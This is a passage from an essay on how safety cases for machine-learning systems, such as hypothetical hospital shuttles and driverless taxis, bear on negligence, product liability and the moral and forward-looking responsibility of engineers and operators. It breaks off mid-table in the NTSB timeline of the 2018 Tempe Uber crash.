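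Even very thorough training leaves some failures in a learned component, but that doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable. Saying that every detector misses someone, for example, doesn't explain why a particular patient was injured. Ryan Conmy and colleagues discuss a warning from other researchers that developers can use the inevitability of bugs in machine learning as an excuse. They reply that developers of safety-critical systems must reduce both the number of bugs and their effects, and document how they did so.

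The second step overlooks the option of not deploying, which was always practicable. Air passengers often have no good alternative to flying, but the hospital already had minibuses. Ryan Conmy and colleagues could reply that the risk must also be tolerable, so the decision to deploy has to pass its own test. Keeping the minibuses would also cause harm if, as in the earlier example, they would kill twice as many people.

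The objection does show that diligence depends on the role. The engineer responsible for the detector may have done everything in her power, while the directors who opened the service before anyone had tested it with wheelchairs did not. They can't defend themselves by saying there was no time for more tests if they chose the opening date.

The third step relies on the company's own account of its conduct, and the company benefits if readers believe it. Independent reviewers and dated records reduce this problem. Choosing a standard to judge the account against is harder. For most technologies, a reasonable engineer follows at least established good practice, but there is little agreement about what good practice is for machine learning.

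The fourth step applies only to accidents that arise from the residual risk, so someone has to decide which accidents those are. If the company wrote in the safety case that a sudden fog bank could blind both sensors before the shuttle stopped, and explained why it accepted that risk, an injury in such fog would arise from the residual risk. If the case never mentioned wheelchairs, the patient's injury came from a hazard that the company missed. The company might still be blameless if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the hazard, but that would be hard to believe on a hospital campus.

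Even when the argument succeeds, it removes only blame. The engineers may still be answerable to the patient, meaning she can fairly ask them to justify what they did, and somebody may still have to compensate her.

### Good practice for learned components

In established fields, much of the evidence for the third step is routine. Ryan Conmy and colleagues use the term *compliance duties* for duties that come from guidance and standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software or ISO 14971 for medical devices. Engineers who follow the relevant standard are less exposed to blame, and those who ignore it may look negligent even if no law requires it. But in 2023 Ryan Conmy and colleagues found a lack of such guidance for learned components. Several of the same researchers later wrote *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues), which cites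 a database of more than 400 AI standards but still reports little consensus on how to develop machine learning safely.

The older standards are hard to extend to machine learning because they rely on tables of measures. Engineers assign each safety function an *integrity level* according to the risk if it fails, then look up suitable measures for that level. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, identify two obstacles to writing such tables for machine learning. The first is that the existing standards don't state how effective their software measures must be, so nobody can check whether a new measure for a neural network is as good as the one it replaces. The second is that machine learning fails too often to meet the numerical targets. At the highest level, a safety function may fail no more than once in 10,000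 demands, but Adler and Klaes put the error rate of typical classifiers at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers had applied many of the usual measures.

Adler and Klaes propose that developers choose measures for each system individually and argue in an assurance case that these measures are sufficient. This fits the technology better, but it gives developers more room to decide what "sufficient" means.

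Two newer documents leave developers less latitude. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It guides developers through work that older standards omitted, including setting safety requirements for a learned component, managing its data, analysing its errors and monitoring it after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and now in a third edition from 2023, requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of that case. It also lists many topics that the writers of a case must consider, and for many of these they must justify any omission.

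These documents make omissions harder to excuse. A developer who never checked which groups were missing from the training data can no longer plausibly claim that nobody in the industry knew this mattered. But neither document sets an acceptable error rate for pedestrian detectors, so a company that follows them has evidence that it considered the right issues but must still justify its decisions.

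### What evidence of diligence looks like

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary working documents, provided that people write them when they make the decisions. For the shuttles, it might include the following:

| Stage | Evidence of diligence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Why the engineers chose these pictures, who labelled them, how many labels they checked, and which groups are scarce | They used the collection because they already had it |
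| Choosing safety measures | The measures they rejected, with costs, benefits and reasons | Somebody wrote the reasons after the accident |
| Testing | Failed and discarded tests as well as successful ones, with the software version | The file contains only passes |
| Decision to open | An engineer's objection in her own words, and the manager's answer | The minutes show unanimous agreement at every meeting |
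| Review | What the reviewers read, who paid them, and what the company changed because of them | They saw only a summary |
| Staffing | The skills each job needs, and how the person doing it acquired them | Nobody on the team had worked with neural networks before |

Rejected safety measures deserve particular attention because a list of the measures a company fitted can't show whether it considered any others. Ryan Conmy and colleagues want the safety case to justify the developers' decisions to leave measures out, because those decisions determine the residual risk. They add that a measure that reduces the risk only slightly may still be worth taking if it is cheap.

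The example of the road-sign database shows how a reviewer can test a written reason. An engineer might write that more than 100,000 pictures were too many to check by hand. But the team could have checked a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen pictures contain no wrong labels, the engineers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Checking 300 pictures at half a minute each takes two and a half hours. Even checking 100,000 would take one person only about 21 working weeks, which a carmaker could probably afford. A reviewer can make this calculation only if the engineers recorded what they did and why.

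The amount of evidence should depend on the possible harm. Ryan Conmy and colleagues would expect a shallower analysis for a system that could cause only minor injuries, as long as its developers justify the depth they chose.

### Negligence

If the injured patient sues the operating company in England for negligence, she has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. A safety case is probably most valuable to the company in this kind of claim, because the dispute is about the company's conduct.

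According to Ryan and colleagues, a court may use industry standards and expert evidence to decide what a company's duties were and whether it met them. Published guidance can be decisive, since a company that assessed the risks diligently, put safety procedures in place and followed the relevant guidelines can argue that it would be unreasonable to hold it liable.

The argument may fail even if the whole industry did the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm. Working radio receivers would have brought the tugs weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A shuttle company could face the same criticism if every company in its industry tested detectors on too few wheelchair users.

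A safety case can also help the patient, who may otherwise have no idea which of several thousand engineering decisions led to her injury. Her lawyers can find in it the assumption that the test encounters resembled those in service, and ask who checked that assumption. They can also compare the case with what the company did. If the company promised that staff would clean the cameras every morning, and the cleaning log is blank for the week of the accident, the company has failed to meet its own standard.

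Few judgments show how courts would weigh such evidence for autonomous systems. Companies often settle, as Uber did with the family of a pedestrian its test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Ryan and colleagues regard that settlement as a missed opportunity to test questions of civil liability, and note that a company may settle partly to avoid setting a precedent.

### Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act

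In a British criminal prosecution, a company may have to prove its own diligence. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public from risks created by their business, so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer charged with breaching this duty must prove, under section 40, that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done".

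The prosecution still has to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the company exposed people to a risk. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors don't have to identify precisely what the employer did wrong. The company must then prove its defence, but only on the balance of probabilities. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal had already accepted that this reversal of the burden is compatible with a fair trial, partly because the accused should know what it did and what else it could have done.

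If the operating company left out the second sensor, a good safety case would let it produce its comparison of the cost with the benefit. The prosecution could reply that the comparison ignored deaths, or that the company never considered a cheaper sensor at the most dangerous crossing. If the company did overlook that crossing, it would have to argue after the accident that the sensor wasn't reasonably practicable, and a court might reasonably suspect that it had worked backwards from that conclusion.

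The offence is exposing people to the risk, whether or not anyone is hurt, so even a company that has never had an accident can need the defence.

### Strict product liability

Under *strict liability*, a defendant can be liable without having been at fault, so diligence is generally no defence. Someone injured by a product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers.

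In Great Britain, the main statute on product liability is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows a European directive of 1985. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Act suits AI and other digital products. The EU has replaced the 1985 directive with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the old rules.

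The new rules work through national legislation, and many countries are late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and listed 13 countries as reporting no significant progress. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, under its special trading arrangements with the EU, but had made little progress by September. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

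Suppose the campus is in Germany and the shuttles arrive in 2027. The patient can sue the shuttles' manufacturer, and also the detector's supplier if its component made the shuttle defective. She can't use these rules against the operating company unless it substantially modified the shuttles.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. A product doesn't become defective merely because a better one exists, so a shuttle manufacturer isn't liable just because a competitor's newer shuttle detects wheelchairs more reliably.

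The safety case still has some value here, because an accident doesn't prove a defect and the manufacturer can use its test results to argue that the shuttle was as safe as people could expect. But a court may decide that patients are entitled to expect a hospital shuttle to stop for a wheelchair in daylight, whatever miss rate the company and its assessors agreed on.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

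Once the patient has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, which describes the draft act, lists design records, testing materials and monitoring data among the evidence a court can order a company to produce. These make up much of a safety case.

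The German parliament extended disclosure to third parties late in the bill's passage. A&O Shearman gives suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities as examples. The patient could therefore obtain test records from the detector's supplier even if she sued only the shuttles' manufacturer. Third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. A court can appoint an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side's lawyers see the result.

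The court presumes that the shuttle was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose what the court has ordered, if the patient shows that the shuttle broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction injured her in ordinary conditions. Driving into a clearly visible wheelchair might count as an obvious malfunction.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the patient would have excessive difficulty proving that the shuttle was defective or that the defect caused her harm, she needs to show only that it is likely. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to invoke. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs good evidence of how the shuttle worked and why it failed.

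#### The state-of-the-art defence

One defence resembles diligence but is much narrower. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It does not matter what the manufacturer knew or whether the necessary test would have been reasonable for a company of its size. In 1997, the European Court of Justice interpreted the state of knowledge in the old directive's matching defence to include the most advanced knowledge, as long as it was accessible.

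Suppose an accessible study had shown that detectors trained on street photographs often miss wheelchairs, but had appeared in a rehabilitation journal that few vehicle engineers read. The shuttles' engineers might have failed to find it even if they were diligent. The manufacturer would still lose this defence, because someone could have discovered the defect.

The defence depends on the state of knowledge both when the product first went on sale and for as long as the manufacturer controls it. A manufacturer that can still send updates to its shuttles therefore has to keep up with research. Countries can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or abolish it for particular types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

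The new directive also restricts the older defence that the defect appeared only after the product went on the market. That defence contributed to the liability gap. A manufacturer can't use it if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If version 4.3 makes the detector worse, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the shuttle was safe when it left the factory with version 4.2.

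If a defect in the shuttle injured the patient, she can recover the full amount from the manufacturer even if someone else's mistake, such as a badly parked van, also contributed, though her own fault could reduce it. A company that has paid can seek a contribution from any other company that is also liable under the directive. A modular safety case could help settle disputes over these contributions because it shows which company promised what. All the companies should keep their records for a long time, since injured people generally have ten years from the product's release to start a claim, and up to 25 if an injury takes years to appear.

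### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The patient's claim against the operating company still requires proof of fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

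The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). When the European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

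Reviving the proposal might not help the patient much. Ryan and colleagues cite a legal review's conclusion that the proposal didn't resolve the technical difficulty of establishing who caused what. For the shuttles, a safety case that links each assumption to the company responsible for it could help more with this than a legal presumption.

### When candour becomes evidence

A candid safety case contains statements that can be used against the company in court. If the company wrote in the shuttles' safety case that the training pictures include few wheelchair users, and opened the service anyway, the patient's lawyers will quote that statement to show that the company knew about the danger. They can quote an engineer's recorded objection for the same purpose. Under strict liability, the statement about the training pictures would also help to show that the defect was discoverable.

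American evidence suggests this fear is reasonable. The economist Kip Viscusi described an accident to nearly 500 people eligible for jury service and asked what damages they would award. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) reports that they tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. They awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value gives a company more reason to fit the improvement. A calculation that British safety law encourages could therefore count against a company before an American jury.

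Lawyers may respond by telling engineers to write less. Engineers could discuss their worst doubts only in person, use vague wording, or send the analysis through the legal department so that the company can claim it is confidential legal advice. The safety case would then lose the information its reviewers most need, and the next engineer to work on the detector might never learn that a colleague had worried about wheelchairs.

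The law also gives companies reasons to keep good records. A British company that can't document its reasoning will find the section 40 defence harder to prove, and a company that defies a disclosure order under the new European rules faces a presumption that its product was defective. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, told a parliamentary hearing on the German bill that he expected the prospect of disclosure to encourage companies to show their evidence early to deter hopeless claims, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

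These incentives reward guarded records more than candid ones. A court can order a company to produce documents, and in Germany to compile existing information into new ones, but it can't recover a doubt that an engineer never wrote down. However, the manufacturer gains little by hiding what its engineers knew, because the state-of-the-art defence depends on what anyone could have discovered. In a negligence claim, a company that recorded the wheelchair problem and tested a remedy is in a better position than one that appears never to have considered it. A company is in the worst position if its records describe a serious danger and show no response, and then the patient arguably ought to win.

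Employers can encourage candour by promoting what safety engineers call a *just culture*, in which people can report mistakes and concerns without fear of blame. But an employer's promise doesn't bind a court. Legislators could protect some records. American law, for example, bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages claims but lets the parties use its investigators' factual findings. For safety cases, legislators might protect engineers' recorded objections but leave test results open to disclosure. Engineers would then have less reason to stay silent, but the injured patient might never learn that someone had warned the company about wheelchairs.

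## Forward-looking responsibility and the other senses of responsibility

The injured patient's claim is about who is responsible for harm that has already happened. The hospital also needs to know who is responsible for keeping the other shuttles safe in the future. People use the same word for both, but in the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible", and researchers at York have adapted his list for autonomous systems.

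### Hart's senses in a single crash

The road-sign example shows how one sense of responsibility can apply without another. Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a junction at an angle, fails to recognise the stop sign, and hits another car. As before, the company trained its sign classifier on a large database in which some pictures are mislabelled.

*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a role. The company's data engineer had the task of choosing suitable pictures, and the classifier had the task of recognising signs. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that machines can have tasks but not duties, which only people and institutions can have. A machine has no legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties because it can't choose to act differently.

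*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test known as NESS, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Here the set might contain the wrong labels, the angle of the sign and the arrival of the other car. If the other conditions would not have been enough without the wrong labels, then the labels were a cause. Investigators may be unable to establish this because it is hard to tell which part of a classifier's training produced a particular failure.

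*Liability responsibility* means being subject to a legal sanction, such as paying damages. *Capacity responsibility* means having the understanding, reasoning and self-control that people need to answer for their actions. Unlike the taxi, the engineer has these capacities.

Hart treated moral blame as a counterpart of legal liability, but the York researchers list *moral responsibility* separately. Porter and colleagues consider the crash *attributable* to anyone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Such a person deserves blame only if they also failed to meet a moral duty or to show the care that people owe one another.

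The people who assembled the database helped cause the crash, but they never expected anyone to rely on their pictures in a car, so the crash probably isn't attributable to them. Ryan Conmy and colleagues suggest that we might instead blame the engineers who used an unsuitable source. Whether those engineers deserve blame depends on what they knew about the pictures and what else they could have used.

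### Looking forward and looking back

Most philosophical work on moral responsibility concerns what people have already done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, for example, sets aside the everyday use in which a "moral responsibility" is an obligation to do something. That use is closer to what a hospital needs when it asks who will keep its shuttles safe.

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that something is the case. They take the idea of "seeing to it" from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* uses "forward-looking" for theories that justify blame by its good effects, which is a different subject.) Suppose the taxi company makes its data engineer responsible for seeing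 to it that the cars recognise stop signs. On Goodin's account, she must satisfy herself that some process will bring this about, check from time to time that it still works, and change it if it doesn't. She needn't label any pictures herself. This gives her more discretion than a duty to do one specific thing, such as checking 300 labels by Friday.

Someone with forward-looking responsibility for an outcome doesn't have to guarantee it. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of a public transport company's director, responsible for passengers' safety. The director must see to it that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them. If a storm or a terrorist attack then kills some passengers, the director may still have met this responsibility. They therefore propose two conditions. The person must know at least one workable process for achieving the outcome, and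 must be able to monitor it and intervene well enough to ensure the outcome in normal circumstances.

People will disagree about which circumstances are normal, but a safety case narrows the disagreement because its writers have to define the operating domain. A terrorist attack is outside any taxi's domain, but a stop sign at an awkward angle is an ordinary part of city driving, so the engineer's responsibility covers it.

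People often deserve blame because they failed to meet a forward-looking responsibility. If the engineer was responsible for making sure the cars recognised stop signs, and she never checked how they handled signs seen from the side, that failure is a reason to blame her for the crash. But people can deserve blame without having had any such responsibility, like a vandal who painted over the sign. If the engineer neglected her checks but the taxi crashed because its brakes failed, she deserves blame for the neglect and not for the crash.

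Forward-looking responsibility can also remain when nobody is to blame. If an investigation cleared everyone, the other taxis would still be running with the same classifier, and somebody would have to correct it.

### Being asked for reasons

Blame is awkward in safety engineering because investigators depend on people telling them what went wrong. Porter and colleagues mention NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid even the word "cause", because staff associate it with blame.

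The York researchers changed their definition for similar reasons. *What's my role?* (2024) still defined moral responsibility as deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Ryan and colleagues later replaced this with *answerability*, which they take from the philosophers Angela Smith and David Shoemaker. People are answerable for something if others can fittingly ask them to justify it. Whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. Ryan and colleagues say that, in their experience of safety engineering and discussions with practitioners, the older concepts could be too condemnatory and restrictive.

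After the taxi crash, a colleague could ask the data engineer why she used that database. She might reply that she had checked a random sample of 300 labels, found no errors, and warned the test team that the database had few pictures taken from the side. That is a good answer, and the colleague would next need to find out what the test team did with the warning. If she replies instead that the database was already on the company's server, she may deserve blame.

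Her colleague can ask before anyone has established that the labels contributed to the crash. Van de Poel and Sand illustrate this point with someone who slaps a friend mid-conversation. The friend can reasonably demand an explanation, even if it turns out that a seizure moved the person's arm. A reasonable suspicion that the person was in control justifies the question.

Answerability makes such questions easier to ask, but not harmless. If colleagues ask an engineer to justify herself two days after a death, she will probably hear an accusation, and a court may later read her reply. The change of definition helps only if the company treats people who answer frankly better than people who stay silent.

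### What a case can show about responsibility

Making someone responsible for keeping a system safe helps the people it might hurt only if that person has an assigned task, knowledge of the risk and the power to act. Knowledge and power correspond roughly to van de Poel and Sand's two conditions. The task must be assigned because someone who knows about a danger and could deal with it may otherwise assume that a colleague already is.

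A safety case can help with all three, as Assumption 4 in the shuttles' argument shows. The assumption is that the cameras are clean and correctly aligned. The writers can *record* the task by naming the depot technician as the person who checks the cameras every morning. The case can *supply* the knowledge, because the technician can follow the argument upwards and find that the detector's miss rate holds only for clean cameras.

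The writers have to *test* whether the technician has the power to act. Checking 12 shuttles at five minutes each takes an hour, so a technician who starts half an hour before the service opens can't finish in time. Authority is harder to check on paper. A manager could smear a lens one morning without warning anyone and see whether the technician can keep that shuttle in the depot when the supervisor is already short of vehicles.

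If the technician passes, the case is evidence about who is responsible for the cameras and whether that person is equipped for the job. If the supervisor sends the shuttle out anyway, the case is evidence that nobody is really looking after the cameras, which the company should want to know before a patient is harmed.

### A supplier, a remote operator and a regulator

Suppose the detector's supplier goes bankrupt two years after the service opens. In the modular case, the supplier promised to correct faults and to tell the other companies about changes. Those tasks are still in the document, but nobody is left to do them. Some of the knowledge needed for them may also be lost, because the engineers who remember why they discarded certain pictures now work elsewhere. The manufacturer may also lack the training data, or the legal right to use it.

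The safety case lets the operating company see at once which claims nobody is maintaining, though it can't replace the supplier. On Goodin's account, the company could delegate the work on the detector but was always responsible for checking that the arrangement worked and replacing it if necessary. A careful company would have named a successor from the start and made the supplier deposit its code and data with a third party. Without these precautions, the company may be able to run the old version for a while, but it would have to stop the service when a serious fault appeared that nobody could fix.

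Suppose the fleet grows to 20 shuttles, and one remote operator watches all of them with instructions to "intervene to prevent collisions". She has the task and knows the risk. But if she looks at each video feed in turn for three seconds, each shuttle goes unwatched for 57 seconds at a time, long enough to travel nearly 400 metres at 25 km/h.

According to Porter and colleagues, a fair role responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. She cannot prevent collisions across 20 shuttles, but she might be able to help shuttles that have already stopped and called her. If each shuttle calls once every two hours and a call takes three minutes, she will be busy half the time, and about half the calls will arrive while she is dealing with another. The delay is tolerable if a stopped shuttle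 can safely wait, but not if it is blocking the ambulance entrance. The task would also conflict with her other duties if her manager judged her by how punctually the shuttles ran.

The connection could also fail. Porter and colleagues imagine an operator on shore who sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit another vessel, but loses contact before she can change its course. The ship's own collision-avoidance system then fails, and several of the other vessel's crew die. Porter and colleagues don't attribute the failure to steer to the operator, because she had no control over it. But if she could have warned the other crew and didn't, she may have to answer for that. The writers of the shuttles' case should therefore set out what the operator can still do without a connection, such as phoning the porters on the campus.

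Finally, if a regulator accepted the shuttles' safety case before the service opened, the company keeps its responsibility. The regulator has its own responsibility to see to it that only services with an adequate case carry passengers. It learned from the case what the service was like on the day of acceptance, but this knowledge goes out of date unless the company has to report changes. Its power depends on whether it can suspend the service and has the staff to investigate. If the regulator failed to notice that the case contained no results for wheelchair users, it has to answer for that, but it has a much stronger defence if the company hid failed tests.

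### Recording a duty and having one

Someone might object that a document can only record duties, not create them. If the shuttles' safety case says that the night porter will report ice on the route, but he has never heard of the document, it would be strange to blame him for not reporting ice.

Van de Poel and Sand give this objection some support. They discuss a diplomat whose government assigns him to resolve the conflict in the Middle East, an outcome beyond his control. They argue that the assignment alone gives him a political or legal task, which becomes a moral responsibility only if he voluntarily accepts it. An engineer whose manager asks her to "ensure the safety of the AI" may be in much the same position.

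The objection is correct, but the argument above depends only on the weaker claim that a case is *evidence* of responsibility. The duties themselves come from laws, contracts, promises and the acceptance of a job. A case whose writers can point to the porter's job description and his signature is better evidence than one that only mentions him.

People can also have responsibilities that nobody wrote down. Van de Poel and Sand think that taking on a new responsibility can be obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the situation is, whether the person is unusually able to help, and how closely they are connected with the problem. All of these factors apply to a technician standing next to a shuttle's stop button as the shuttle rolls toward a patient. She can't excuse herself by saying that the safety case assigned emergency stops to the remote operator.

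A different objection is that past diligence doesn't prove future care. The people who tested the detector may leave, and their replacements may be careless. The company may cut the depot's staff after a bad year. Ryan Conmy and colleagues want a safety case to show that relevant people's duties "have been, and are being, performed", but evidence from before the opening can support only the first claim. The second needs recent evidence, such as last week's camera checks and the latest drill result. On opening day, the case can show that particular people have accepted their tasks and are able to do them. That is a good reason to expect them to take care, but a reader two years later should ask for newer evidence.

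### When nobody deserves the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the responsibility gap into the debate about AI when he described it in 2004. He was concerned with machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully control or predict what they will do.

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are at least four gaps in responsibility. One is a gap in blame, and two others concern people's ability to explain what a system did, either to those it affected or to the public. The fourth is forward-looking, because it concerns whether the people who design and use a system are sufficiently aware of their obligations and sufficiently able and motivated to meet them. A safety case can help most with the fourth, because its writers can look for unassigned tasks and missing knowledge or power before anyone is hurt.

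It can also narrow the gap in blame. The taxi's engineers couldn't control how the classifier would respond to one particular sign, but they could control which pictures they used, how many labels they checked and whether the cars went into service. A record of those decisions directs attention to things people can fairly answer for. It also makes it harder for a company to use its system's complexity as an excuse, or to talk as if it had transferred its moral duties to the software, which Porter and colleagues regard as illegitimate.

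They go further and argue that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless we allow it to "simply evaporate". This does not always hold for blame, because under their own conditions an outcome is attributable only to someone who could reasonably have foreseen it. If a diligent team meets a failure that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is to blame. Somebody still needs to explain the failure and prevent the next one.

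Ryan and colleagues report the view of Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) that a responsibility gap can be valuable because it avoids unfair blame, and because handing a decision to an AI system can relieve people of a burden. For example, a doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed may be troubled by that decision for the rest of her life, and might be glad if a system made it.

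Ryan and colleagues reject this as a reason to leave gaps alone. They want to clarify and reduce them to keep people out of positions where they could be unfairly blamed and to let others learn from mistakes, not to punish anyone. This is a good reply as far as future safety is concerned, but it doesn't show that every gap in blame is bad. There is nothing wrong with blaming nobody when nobody did wrong. However, the decision still has to be made when the doctor is relieved of it. Somebody chose the rule by which the system allocates beds, and somebody has to notice if the system keeps turning away the same kind of patient.

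### Many hands

Sometimes many people do something wrong, but none of them does enough to seem responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome, so some people escape blame they deserve and others are blamed unfairly.

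Van de Poel and Sand discuss a small version of the problem in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and any two of the three amounts are enough to poison it. Each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned anyway, but Van de Poel and Sand are inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest asking whether the person's contribution would have made the difference in some possible situation, although they concede that this condition may be too weak. The NESS test gives the same result, because each amount is a necessary part of a pair that would have been sufficient. Similarly, if three people each mislabelled a batch of stop signs, and any two batches were enough to spoil the classifier, each person would be causally responsible even though the other two batches would have spoiled it anyway.

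Real cases involve far more people. Ryan and colleagues describe a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop complications such as a heart attack. Its developers trained it on records that many clinics built up over years. Patients from more deprived backgrounds had about 15% of their data missing, compared with about 5% for other patients, so the tool may be less accurate for the more deprived group. No single clinician's missing entry made a noticeable difference. The clinicians kept records to treat their patients, and nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system.

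There may be nobody to blame for the missing data, but Ryan and colleagues give the developer forward-looking responsibility for compensating for it, because the developer has the technical skills. Assigning this kind of responsibility is the main thing a safety case can do about the problem of many hands. Its writers can't reconstruct thousands of small contributions, and Ryan and colleagues accept that documenting every relevant decision is infeasible. But the writers can make one person or team responsible for each claim as a whole, such as the claim that the records are complete enough for every group of patients. That person or team then can't excuse gaps in the records by saying that other people were responsible for them.

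Putting one name against a claim carries its own risk, because people will look first at whoever is named when something goes wrong.

### The liability sink

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) consider a doctor whose AI system recommends a treatment, such as starting a patient on insulin. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement. Yet NHS England's guidance leaves the final decision to a health professional, who may be legally accountable for it. The doctor then absorbs liability for other people's choices, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Lawton, who was head of clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, declared that he was himself a potential liability sink as a competing interest.

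A patient's lawyers have practical reasons to sue the doctor. Proving that an opaque product is defective is expensive, while a negligence claim against the doctor requires less evidence. Her employer will usually pay, but only after a finding that she was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can still harm her professionally and personally, and that the arrangement gives software companies little incentive to make their systems work better than profit requires. A doctor who worked in psychiatry, interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, expected that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

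Drivers can be in the same position. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact. No driver can take over safely in that time, but under fault-based rules such as Britain's, the driver would probably be liable. In other cases, the driver may deserve some of the blame. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe was negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

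A badly written safety case can make someone a liability sink. Developers who can't make a diabetes tool accurate enough may write that "the clinician will review every recommendation" and count this as a safety measure. This makes the risk look lower on paper, and after an accident the sentence becomes evidence against the clinician.

If a safety case relies on clinicians to review a tool's advice, its writers should have to support that claim as they would a claim about a sensor. They would need to show that clinicians have time to review the advice, can tell when it is wrong and feel free to reject it. One way to test this is to include wrong recommendations in a simulated clinic and count how many the clinicians catch. If the clinicians miss half, the developers can't rely on review to make the tool safe and have to change the tool or the task. Lawton and colleagues suggest a tool that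 predicts the results of each possible treatment without recommending one. The clinician and patient then weigh the options together, and the clinician is responsible for a decision she understood and made.

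## Writing roles and duties into the case

A safety case can assign tasks only to roles its writers have thought of. Ryan Conmy and colleagues tested whether an ordinary safety analysis would find all the roles that matter, using an accident that investigators had already examined in detail. In that accident, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

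### The Tempe collision

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. Shortly before ten at night it was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, and Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

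| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
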